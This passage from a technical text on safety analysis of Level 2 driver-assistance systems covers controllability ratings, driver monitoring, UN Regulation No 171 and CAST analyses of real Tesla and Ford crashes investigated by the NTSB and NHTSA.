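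The controllability rating also depends on how often drivers are inattentive. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of attentive drivers can control a failure but only 50% of inattentive ones can. If drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, the overall share who can control it is 94%, which is C2. If they are inattentive 20% of the time, the share is 89%, which is C3. A trial that included only attentive drivers would have supported C1 in both cases. The manufacturer should therefore report the trial results together with how often drivers are inattentive in normal use and the speed, distance and software version tested.

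### Human reliability analysis

A different approach is human reliability analysis, in which analysts break a task into steps, estimate the probability of an error at each step, and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure or poor displays. The nuclear industry developed much of the method to include operators in its calculations of plant risk.

Its main attraction here is that it deals with dependence openly. In THERP, one of the older techniques, an analyst starts with the probability N that a person would make an error if nothing else had gone wrong. If the previous step has failed, the analyst raises N according to how closely the two steps are linked:

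| Dependence | Adjusted probability | If N is 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The 1-in-5 miss rate in the invented example lies between moderate and high dependence. But THERP's formulas describe links between human tasks, such as two checks by the same operator, so applying them to a driver and a neural network is only an analogy. Choosing a row is a matter of judgement and can change the result fiftyfold. The table is still useful as a warning that assuming no dependence is a strong claim, since even "low" dependence makes a 1-in-100 error six times as likely.

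The data are a bigger problem. Many of the original estimates concern trained operators who follow written procedures and have minutes to respond, whereas a driver has no procedure for event (a) and less than a second to act. To estimate drivers' error rates directly, researchers would need to know how often the automation made a dangerous error and how often the driver caught it. But unlike crashes, the errors that customers catch usually leave no record. The rate may also change with the next software update.

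A simpler calculation avoids some of this by comparing the time drivers need with the time they have. Suppose that attentive drivers take a median of 1.2 seconds to start braking in event (a), and that their times are log-normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the logarithm. These figures are invented, but a simulator study could provide real ones. About 17% of drivers would then brake within the 0.9 seconds available. If the stopped vehicle came into view 30 metres earlier, drivers would have another second, and 89% would brake in time.

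Neither percentage is reliable enough for a safety case without real measurements, and 89% would still be C3. The comparison is more robust because, for any plausible spread of reaction times, an extra second helps far more drivers than asking them to react a tenth of a second faster. Designers can provide some of that second by lowering the car's speed, increasing its following distance or warning the driver earlier.

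## Choosing and testing safeguards

A risk rating helps designers decide how much effort to put into a hazard, but not what to build. To decide that, they turn each unsafe control action into a safety constraint, a rule about what must always or never happen. In event (a), the automation does not brake for a stopped vehicle that the car ahead was hiding (A1). The matching constraint is that the automation must brake in time for any stopped vehicle in its lane. No perception network can guarantee this, so designers also need constraints that hold when the network is wrong.

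Constraints on the driver are trickier. "The driver must brake in time" has the right form, but no designer can enforce it. The designer has to rewrite it in terms of something the car controls, such as what the driver can see or how much time the driver has to react.

| Unsafe control action | Constraint that designers can enforce | Possible measure | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A1:** automation does not brake | The car keeps enough distance for a driver to stop, even if the network misses an obstacle | Longer following distance | Reveal a stopped vehicle at various distances |
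| **D3:** driver waits, then brakes too late | The driver can tell whether the car has detected an obstacle while there is still time to brake | Head-up display that marks detected vehicles | Compare braking times with and without the display |
| **A8:** steering stops partway through a bend | The automation keeps steering until the driver has hold of the wheel | Gradual fade-out of the steering | Cut the camera signal in bends and measure the drift |
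| **D5:** driver does not steer after the dropout | The driver learns at once that the steering has stopped | Sound and a vibrating seat | Count the drivers who grip the wheel in time |

The wording of a constraint affects how strictly anyone can test it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for Level 2 assistance, words its requirements in three ways. A system must meet a "shall" requirement in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances that make success impossible, and "shall be designed to" covers properties that an assessor can check more easily in the design than on the road. Under one clause, a system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the collision or reduce its severity. In event (a), the car detects no risk, so it could hit the stopped vehicle without breaching that clause.

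### Ranking the measures

Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to relying on someone's reaction to it. The table ranks measures for event (a) and for event (b), the silent loss of lane centring in a bend.

| Rank | Event (a) | Event (b) | Hazard the measure may create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Remove the hazard | Follow at a longer distance | Keep steering until the driver takes the wheel | Other cars cut into the gap; a held steering angle is wrong once the bend ends |
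| 2. Restrict use | Limit the speed | Require hands on the wheel in tighter bends | Faster traffic comes up behind; drivers lose track of which rule applies |
| 3. Improve detection | Train the network on such scenes; add another type of sensor | Detect worn markings farther ahead | More braking for objects that aren't there |
| 4. Keep the driver attentive | Monitor gaze | Monitor gaze and hands | Drivers learn to ignore or satisfy the monitor |
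| 5. Warn | Possible only if some sensor detects the vehicle | Warn before the steering stops | A startled driver steers too hard |
| 6. Train | Teach drivers to cover the brake when the car ahead changes lane | Teach the meaning of the symbols | Designers rely on knowledge that drivers have forgotten |

A longer following distance can help many more drivers brake in time, without any change to the neural network. At 30 metres per second, each extra second behind the car ahead adds 30 metres to the distance at which the stopped vehicle comes into view. This gives the driver an extra second to respond, and in the earlier invented example, an extra second raised the share of drivers braking in time from 17% to 89%. But a carmaker can satisfy the regulation's clause on following distance merely by displaying the current setting, or by telling the driver on first use that the setting is below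 2 seconds.

A speed limit also gives the driver more time. A driver who needs 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop from 85 km/h in 87 metres, just short of a vehicle 90 metres away. But few people would want a motorway assistant that works only up to 85 km/h, and some would switch it off.

For event (b), the designers could restrict hands-off use by the radius of the bend. At this speed, a driver with 0.9 metres to spare and a 2-second reaction time barely stays in lane if the radius is 2,000 metres. The car could ask for hands on the wheel in any bend tighter than that, with some margin. Keeping the steering going is better still, but if the software can only hold its last steering angle, the car will drift out of its lane when the road straightens, as quickly as it would have drifted in the bend.

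The regulation requires the car to reduce assistance gradually after a detected failure, if that is safe. At the limits of the feature, the car must avoid a sudden loss of steering support when a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking and the driver isn't steering. By that point, the car in event (b) has used up its 0.9 metres.

Emergency braking is a detection measure that needs no driver. UNECE requires it on these cars and forbids the assistant to suppress it. The regulation treats a collision as imminent if braking below 5 metres per second squared can't avoid it. Event (a) reaches that threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle comes into view, since 30² ÷ (2 × 90) is exactly 5. Emergency braking is therefore needed from that moment, but if it depends on the same camera and network as the assistant, it will probably fail to detect the vehicle too.

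The ranking is a default. In event (b), a warning 5 seconds before the steering stops could do more good than a better-trained network.

### Monitoring the driver

One of the two main ways carmakers check on a driver is a sensor in the steering column that measures torque, the twisting force of a hand on the wheel. Because it detects only force, it may miss a light, steady grip or register a water bottle hanging from the wheel as a hand. It also can't be used to check attention in a car that allows hands-free driving.

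The alternative is a camera that estimates where the driver is looking. The original text of the regulation requires monitoring both hands and eyes. The camera software must use gaze, and may use head position if it can't determine gaze or if head position shows a lapse in attention sooner. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away.

A driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. By that rule alone, someone could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.9 seconds and the road for 0.2, and spend 96% of the journey looking at the phone without triggering a request. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, but lets them choose the method.

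If the driver keeps looking away, the car must escalate its response. These are the latest permitted times in the original text:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take over the steering at once, and possibly the speed | 390 metres |
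| 18 seconds | Start of a controlled stop | 540 metres |

This sequence suits a driver who has fallen asleep or become absorbed in a message. It helps little in event (a), where the car reaches the stopped vehicle 3 seconds after that vehicle comes into view. A driver who looked away one second before the vehicle came into view would hit it before the first request.

The controlled stop can itself create a hazard. If the car can change lanes at its own suggestion or initiative, it must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway. A car that cannot do this may have to stop in its lane, where it becomes the stopped vehicle in event (a) for another driver.

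Manufacturers must also design the car to lock out the assistant after prolonged inattention, at the latest when the car begins a second such stop. The lockout removes a convenience that the driver has abused, but it leaves a tired or distracted person to drive without help, and it lasts only until the next engine start.

### Eyes on the road and readiness to act

UNECE acknowledges that current driver monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". This is the main reason the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to rules that allow hands-off driving. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), ETSC argues that a driver whose mind is elsewhere lacks the awareness needed to prevent a crash, even with their eyes on the road.

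A test-track study of almost exactly the situation in event (a) supports the objection. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent the crashes either.

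If 28% of drivers can't avoid the harm, the hazard belongs in C3, the worst controllability class. The trial is also evidence against two of the lower-ranked measures, reminders and instruction, at least for drivers who have just watched the car drive perfectly for half an hour. Monitoring still has some value, since a driver who isn't looking is surely worse off.

Physiological sensors might eventually help. Azimi and colleagues note that heart rate and skin conductance can reveal changes in a driver's state even when visible behaviour stays the same. In their simulator experiment, which also measured blood flow in the front of the brain, these measures responded to the extra tasks less consistently than a carmaker would want for an alarm.

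### The monitor's own misses and false alarms

Monitoring software often relies on machine learning too, so it will miss some lapses and report some that didn't happen. Analysts should give it its own row in the table of unsafe control actions. It can fail to warn, warn without reason, warn too late or stop warning too soon.

In the earlier invented example, 99% of attentive drivers and 50% of inattentive ones can control a failure. If drivers are inattentive 20% of the time, 89% can control it overall. Suppose we add a monitor that misses 10% of lapses longer than 5 seconds, and that half of the inattentive time consists of shorter lapses, which never trigger a warning.

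| Monitor | Time inattentive | Drivers who can control the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 89% |
| Warns after 5 seconds, misses 10% of longer lapses | 11% | 94% |
| Warns after 5 seconds, misses none | 10% | 94% |
| Warns sooner, so that only a quarter of inattentive time is too short to count; misses 10% of the rest | 6.5% | 96% |

The calculation overstates the monitor's benefit because it treats every lapse the monitor catches as if it had never happened. Even so, perfect detection hardly changes the result, while an earlier warning improves it noticeably. A manufacturer that reports only a miss rate therefore omits the more important figure, which is how early the warning comes.

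However, earlier warnings will probably include more false ones. Suppose a monitor checks the driver every 5 seconds, detects inattention 90% of the time, and wrongly warns an attentive driver 2% of the time. It makes 1,000 checks in about 83 minutes. If the driver is inattentive for 100 of them, the monitor gives 90 correct warnings and 18 false ones. If a more careful driver is inattentive for only 10, it gives 9 correct warnings and about 20 false ones. More than two-thirds of the careful driver's warnings are false, so the drivers who supervise best have the most reason to ignore them.

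The monitor and the perception network can also fail together, for instance when low sun dazzles the road-facing camera and makes the driver put on sunglasses. If gaze detection is temporarily lost, the original regulation only bars the assistant from taking the car out of its lane. That would not help in event (a), where the danger is already in the lane.

### Trials of warnings and shared steering

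Studies of takeover warnings mostly test what happens after the car issues one. Azimi and colleagues reviewed this research and found that combinations of sound, light and vibration generally produce faster and more reliable responses than a single type of signal. Alerts that adapt to the driver's state have also improved takeovers. The finding on combined signals supports adding a sound and a vibration to the dashboard symbol for event (b). These additions would not help with event (a), where nothing triggers a warning.

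Another option is to keep the driver steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The drivers controlled the steering wheel but not the pedals, and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each of eight automated runs, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

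Four of the runs used haptic shared control and four used traded control. In the traded runs, the automation gave up all control once the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton metres. It began to take control back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. The results below give each difference in standard deviations, which measure the variation in the data.

| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control |
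| --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the silent failure | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Smallest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 |
| Maximum steering torque by the driver | Lower by 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Conflict between the two steering torques | No clear difference |

Some of the large difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. They stopped the clock under haptic control when the driver's and the automation's torques conflicted, but under traded control when authority passed to the driver.

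Time to collision has the same definition in both modes and is a more direct measure of safety. It improved modestly (p = 0.03), but the improvement would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons the researchers made.

The drivers also knew that the automation might steer them into a collision, and it did so in every automated run. A motorway driver may go months without such a failure. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating control rather than as general results about drivers, and acknowledge that neither mode was state of the art. For the motorway assistant, the trial is a reason to test hands-on steering in bends against the hands-off version, with drivers who don't expect a failure.

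The more the two torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Some said that the wheel resisted them, and one felt less responsible when the car forced a movement. This is the hazard in D8, where the driver gives in to the automation's resistance. The regulation limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons. On a wheel with a radius of 18 centimetres, that is 9 newton metres, or 45 times the threshold in the simulator. A car can therefore comply with the regulation and still resist the driver strongly.

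Surprisingly, drivers who reacted later to the failures also tended to report more control. Drivers' reports of feeling in control are therefore not a sound reason to accept a safeguard.

Lockouts and training need long trials, because drivers change their behaviour only after they have experienced a lockout or heard about one, and what they learn from a training video may fade within weeks. A useful trial would follow people in their own cars for several months, assign the lockout or training at random, and count long glances away from the road per hour of assisted driving. It should also record what drivers do after a lockout, including whether they restart the car to clear it.

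### UN Regulation No. 171 in late 2026

The original regulation took effect in September 2024. It left the hands-off requirements blank and required a hands-on request within 5 seconds of the driver letting go, or within 10 if the camera confirmed the driver was looking at the road. The hands-off motorway assistant could not have met those rules.

Since 26 September 2025, a first revision, the "01 series", has been binding on the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). It lets the car suspend hands-on requests. The manufacturer must then allow for the time a driver needs to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). It must assume at least 1 second unless it can show that other measures keep the car controllable.

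One second is a minimum response time, and designing to it would be a mistake. In event (b), a driver who grips the wheel after 1 second has drifted 45 centimetres and is still in the lane, but one who takes 2 seconds has left it. The manufacturer needs to measure response times in drivers who have had their hands in their laps for an hour.

The "02 series" goes further, covering system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than motorways and during hands-off driving, along with stronger driver monitoring, according to *UN R171* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, such as overtaking, the car acts without waiting for the driver's confirmation. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), on the same site, reports that UN delegates adopted the series in June 2026. The 01 series became binding after a six-month notification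 period. If the same applies to the 02 series, it can't take effect before late December 2026, and the 01 series remains the latest version in force until then.

The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) show that some governments had doubts. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but thought the new hands-off and system-initiated functions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The task force's chair replied that the revisions added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. The reply did not say whether the earlier versions had been evaluated, and a regulation can have no known defects either because it works or because nobody has collected the data.

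The new functions also change the hazard analysis. If the motorway assistant decides to overtake, the responsibility table no longer lists "change lane" as the driver's task, and the driver must now judge a manoeuvre they did not choose. An analyst would need to add unsafe control actions for the automation, such as moving into the path of a faster car, and for the driver, such as cancelling the manoeuvre halfway.

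### Consumer ratings

Consumer ratings can reward carmakers for exceeding the legal minimum. The car-testing programme Euro NCAP used a "balance principle" to grade motorway assistants in its *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020). A car earned credit for its assistance only up to its score for keeping the driver engaged, so better steering could not make up for weak monitoring. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has also scored driver engagement in its main star rating.

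The United States does not apply the UN regulation, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates safeguards there. Its criteria include whether a car monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its alerts quickly and locks out drivers who don't respond. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

The Institute's criteria conflict with the 02 series of the UN rules on one point. The Institute requires the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change, while the UN rules will permit system-initiated changes. The UN rules do not oblige carmakers to offer these, so the designers of the motorway assistant can satisfy both by keeping the confirmation until a trial shows that drivers supervise unrequested manoeuvres as well as those they have confirmed.

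## Learning from crashes and incident reports

Event (a) happened on a real road in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla was following another car on a motorway with its Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. The car ahead changed lanes to avoid a fire engine parked across the lane. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph (50 km/h), half a second after its collision warning sounded.

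The case appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), which is mainly about the crash that killed Walter Huang in Mountain View two months later. Crashes like these can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for, but only if investigators can establish what the car and the driver each did.

### Securing the data

Evidence about the automation is easy to lose. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed its driver. The Ford was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what the car had recorded:

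- The airbag module held 5 seconds of speed, braking and steering data.
- The driver-monitoring module held 5 seconds of gaze data, which Ford had to extract with a tool that is not on sale.
- The module that should have stored camera images and detected objects had recorded nothing about the crash.
- The data sent wirelessly to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact.

Nobody knows whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it and the software discarded the detection. US rules specify what an airbag module must record, but don't require driver-assistance data to be recorded. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from an online forum.

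An investigator should keep the car's modules, note the software version, and ask the manufacturer at once to preserve any wireless data. Phone logs, other drivers' dashcam footage and the state of the road matter too. Four days after the Mountain View crash, NTSB investigators drove the same stretch at the same time of day. They found minor glare and worn but visible lane markings, which the highway department later repainted.

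### The last ten seconds at Mountain View

Huang was driving to work. At the crash site, an exit lane splits off to the left, leaving a widening triangle of paved road, called a gore, in front of a concrete barrier. The NTSB reconstructed the timeline from a memory card in the car.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 6 | Follows a car about 25 metres ahead at 64 to 66 mph | Has a game open on his phone |
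| 5.9 | Steers left towards the gore, 171 metres from the barrier | Applies no detectable force to the wheel |
| 3.9 | No longer detects a car ahead; starts to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 | Still applies no force |
| 0 | Hits the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph (114 km/h), with no warning or emergency braking | Has neither braked nor steered |

A driver who noticed the first wrong steering movement would have had nearly 4 seconds to start braking at 7 metres per second squared and still stop in time. That is far more than the 0.9 seconds in event (a), so an attentive driver could probably have avoided this crash.

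The driver monitoring could not have helped, because Autopilot gave its first visual warning in those conditions only after 3 minutes without force on the wheel, and Huang's last hands-off period lasted about 6 seconds. He had received two visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the trip.

### CAST, step by step

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for applying the STAMP accident model after a loss. An analyst uses the same kind of control diagram as in STPA, but asks why the existing controls did not prevent this accident. The NTSB did not use CAST, but its evidence is detailed enough to work through the method's five parts.

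**Assembling the facts.** The loss is Huang's death. The hazards are that the car left its lane without the driver intending it (H2) and was then too close to an obstacle to stop (H1). The analyst adds the timeline and, without assigning blame, asks why the car steered left, why Huang did not respond, and why the crash cushion that should have softened the impact was already crushed.

A diagram of the control structure shows Huang and Autopilot controlling the car, Tesla controlling the design of Autopilot, and NHTSA overseeing Tesla. It also includes two state bodies, the California Highway Patrol and the highway department Caltrans, which were responsible for reporting and repairing damage to the cushion. Apple belongs in the diagram too because it employed Huang and had supplied the phone.

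**Examine each controller.** The analyst asks what each one did and why it may have seemed reasonable at the time.

| Controller | Contribution | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot's steering | Left the lane | Lost track of the lane or followed the clearer line on the left, in the view of Tesla's engineers |
| Autopilot's cruise control | Accelerated towards the barrier | Detected no car ahead and was below its set speed |
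| Huang | Did not intervene | Probably distracted by the game, and relying too much on Autopilot |
| Tesla | Allowed long hands-off periods; did not design emergency braking to detect such barriers | Used force on the wheel to measure attention; the industry designed and tested such braking mainly for vehicles |
| NHTSA | Tested emergency braking only up to 45 mph and only against vehicles | Preferred to act on defects as they emerged |
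| Highway Patrol and Caltrans | Left the cushion crushed for 11 days | The patrol did not report the damage; Caltrans found it after 8 days but had to find a replacement while its crews were on storm duty |

The entry for Huang needs more work because he knew about this spot. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly steered him into the barrier there. The car's logs show two such movements in what appears to be the same area, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within 2 seconds. It is therefore a poor explanation to say that he didn't understand the system's limits. Perhaps two easy recoveries made the fault seem manageable, or perhaps it occurred too rarely to keep him on guard. We can't tell which from the logs. Another question is whether Tesla's engineers could have noticed from them that a driver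 was repeatedly overriding the steering at one place.

**Crash analysis should look for flaws in the whole structure.** These are often failures of communication between controllers. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict the system to suitable conditions and improve its driver monitoring. By 2020 it had rated Tesla's response to both requests unacceptable. The crash cushion that Huang's car struck had been hit at least five times in three years. The driver who crushed it on 12 March was travelling at over 75 mph and survived. The NTSB concluded that Huang most likely would have survived too if Caltrans had repaired the cushion in time.

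The NTSB issued nine new recommendations, including performance standards for driver monitoring, tests of emergency braking against roadside barriers, and a default lock on distracting phone functions while the user is driving.

CAST adds little evidence here because the NTSB had already looked well beyond the driver, but it does change the emphasis. The NTSB identified the steering error and Huang's failure to respond as the probable cause, the monitoring as a contributing factor, and the cushion as a reason his injuries were so severe. A CAST analyst would not need to rank these factors, and would pursue the unanswered question about the override logs.

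### Which causes recur

Two other Teslas on Autopilot drove under lorries crossing the road, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The NTSB's final reports are *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The table compares the NTSB's findings on these crashes with its findings on the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024.

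| Crash | Driver | Design and oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williston | Inattentive because of overreliance on automation | Autopilot permitted long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance |
| Delray Beach | Inattentive because of overreliance | Autopilot permitted disengagement; Tesla did not limit where it worked; NHTSA had no method of checking such limits |
| San Antonio | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen; overreliance | The automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stopped car |
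| Philadelphia | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone; overreliance and misuse | Ford allowed the assistant to run about 27 mph over the limit in roadworks |

Overreliance appears in all four crashes, but the evidence for it varies. In San Antonio, the evidence includes gaze data. In Philadelphia, where two people died, alcohol alone could explain much of the driver's inaction, and the NTSB describes the causes as "potentially interacting". Other road users also contributed to at least three of the crashes. Both lorry drivers failed to give way, and the Honda's driver may have stopped in the middle lane because he was drunk.

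Ford had fixed some of the weaknesses found in the Tesla crashes by restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and monitoring drivers with a camera instead of relying on wheel force. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds reset the monitoring system's 5-second timer. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and the system still classified him as attentive. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not have distinguished looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

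The BlueCruise crashes also involved a deliberate limit. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. Emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to respond reliably in such conditions. According to KVIA, Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the other findings because the limit was part of the design.

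The NTSB made six new recommendations in 2026. It asked Ford to detect when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and curb speeding. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recording of driver-assistance data, and automatic crash notification to manufacturers. It also asked the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines for Level 2 systems.

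### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

The NTSB investigates a few crashes in depth and can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can examine hundreds and press a manufacturer to recall its cars. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. Its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* explains that the agency later widened the inquiry to examine whether Autopilot undermined the driver's supervision.

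NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use.

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
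| Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable Tesla feature | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

It would be wrong to call all 956 crashes "Autopilot crashes", because NHTSA excluded 377 of them. NHTSA's text gives 49 injuries for the 211 frontal crashes, but the true number is probably higher because its table counts injuries only for the 143 crashes it analysed in detail.

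NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for 2 to 5 seconds, the range that includes event (a), in another 42. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These figures support NHTSA's conclusion that drivers were not sufficiently engaged. They don't show how often drivers miss a hazard, because the sample excludes drivers who reacted in time and avoided a crash.

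The accidental cancellations closely resemble event (b). The detailed analysis included 55 of them, and in 43 the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the steering stopped.

### The recall and the newer inquiries

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, covering every model with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and changed them through a software update. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role.

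NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the successor to the Beta, is also Level 2. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as glare, fog or dust. It opened another in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights. Shepardson reported in March 2026 that NHTSA also had three investigations into BlueCruise pending, but an open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

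### What the Standing General Order counts

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a person being taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, a deployed airbag, or a vehicle that had to be towed.

The reporting threshold excludes minor collisions and every error that a driver caught. It includes crashes in which the driver switched the assistant off 20 seconds earlier and then made an unrelated mistake, so a report doesn't establish that the automation contributed to the crash.

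Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest manufacturer had filed 99, and nine had filed fewer than 10 each. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars had sent automatically, whereas Ford's wireless data did not include airbag deployment. Tesla's count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police.

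Some crashes also appear more than once in the raw file, partly because companies submit updates. Many narratives are missing because companies can withhold them as confidential. For these two reasons, the 2025 taxonomy of driver-assistance limits had to discard about four-fifths of the reports it started with.

The file also does not include the distance driven with driver assistance on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect that figure, and in 2020 it rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

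### Why counts do not give rates

Suppose two manufacturers file very different numbers of reports. All the figures are invented.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports filed | 2,400 | 35 |
| Share of qualifying crashes it learns about | 80% | 10% |
| Actual qualifying crashes | 3,000 | 350 |
| Distance driven with the assistant on | 10 billion km | 500 million km |
| Crashes per million km | 0.3 | 0.7 |

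A files nearly 70 times as many reports as B, but its crash rate is less than half of B's.

The lower crash count after the Tesla recall also doesn't show how many crashes the update prevented. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA placed 216 newly reported crashes in its three main categories, about 18 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall cover about four and a half months, or fewer than 5 a month, a drop of about three-quarters. But some cars received the update late, some reports had not yet arrived, and the 20 were only the cases NHTSA had identified when it opened the inquiry.

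Comparing assisted with manual driving requires more than the distance driven in each. Suppose that cars crash 0.3 times per million km on motorways and 1.2 times on other roads, whether or not the assistant is on. If motorways make up 95% of the assisted distance but only 30% of the manual distance, the overall rates are about 0.35 crashes per million km for assisted driving and 0.93 for manual. The assistant appears to prevent 63% of crashes, although it prevents none. A fair comparison needs similar roads, weather, drivers and cars, and the same definition of a crash. Tesla's published rates, for example, typically count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired.

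### Do Level 2 features reduce crashes?

The most useful comparison described by the NTSB is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 capability with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, it did not find a lower crash rate for the cars with Level 2. The Institute concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience.

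By contrast, there is good evidence that collision warning and emergency braking reduce crashes. When a manufacturer presents the benefits of a whole package as benefits of automated steering, they may come from these other features instead.

The study cannot rule out a modest effect, because it compared cars by their equipment, not by whether the assistant was on. If drivers used the assistant for 10% of their distance and it prevented 30% of crashes over that distance, total crashes would fall by only 3%, which would be hard to detect. A modest increase in crashes could be missed for the same reason. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems.

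### From the crash back to the design

For the team behind the hands-off motorway assistant, these cases call for changes to the analysis even though none of the cars was theirs.

The earlier table of unsafe control actions doesn't cover what Autopilot did at Mountain View. It includes steering that stops, resumes too early or opposes the driver, but not steering that takes the car out of its lane, and it has no row for acceleration. The team should add "steers out of the lane along the wrong line" (H2) and "accelerates towards an obstacle once the car ahead has gone" (H1).

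The San Antonio crash adds a possible cause to A1, the failure to brake in event (a). With the motorway assistant on, the car travels at 108 km/h, just above the speed at which Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. If the team's supplier has set a similar limit, retraining the perception network will not make the cruise control brake.

Several assumptions about the driver also have to change:

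- **"A driver whom the camera rates as attentive is watching the road."** San Antonio is a counterexample, so the team needs to find out how often this happens in ordinary use.
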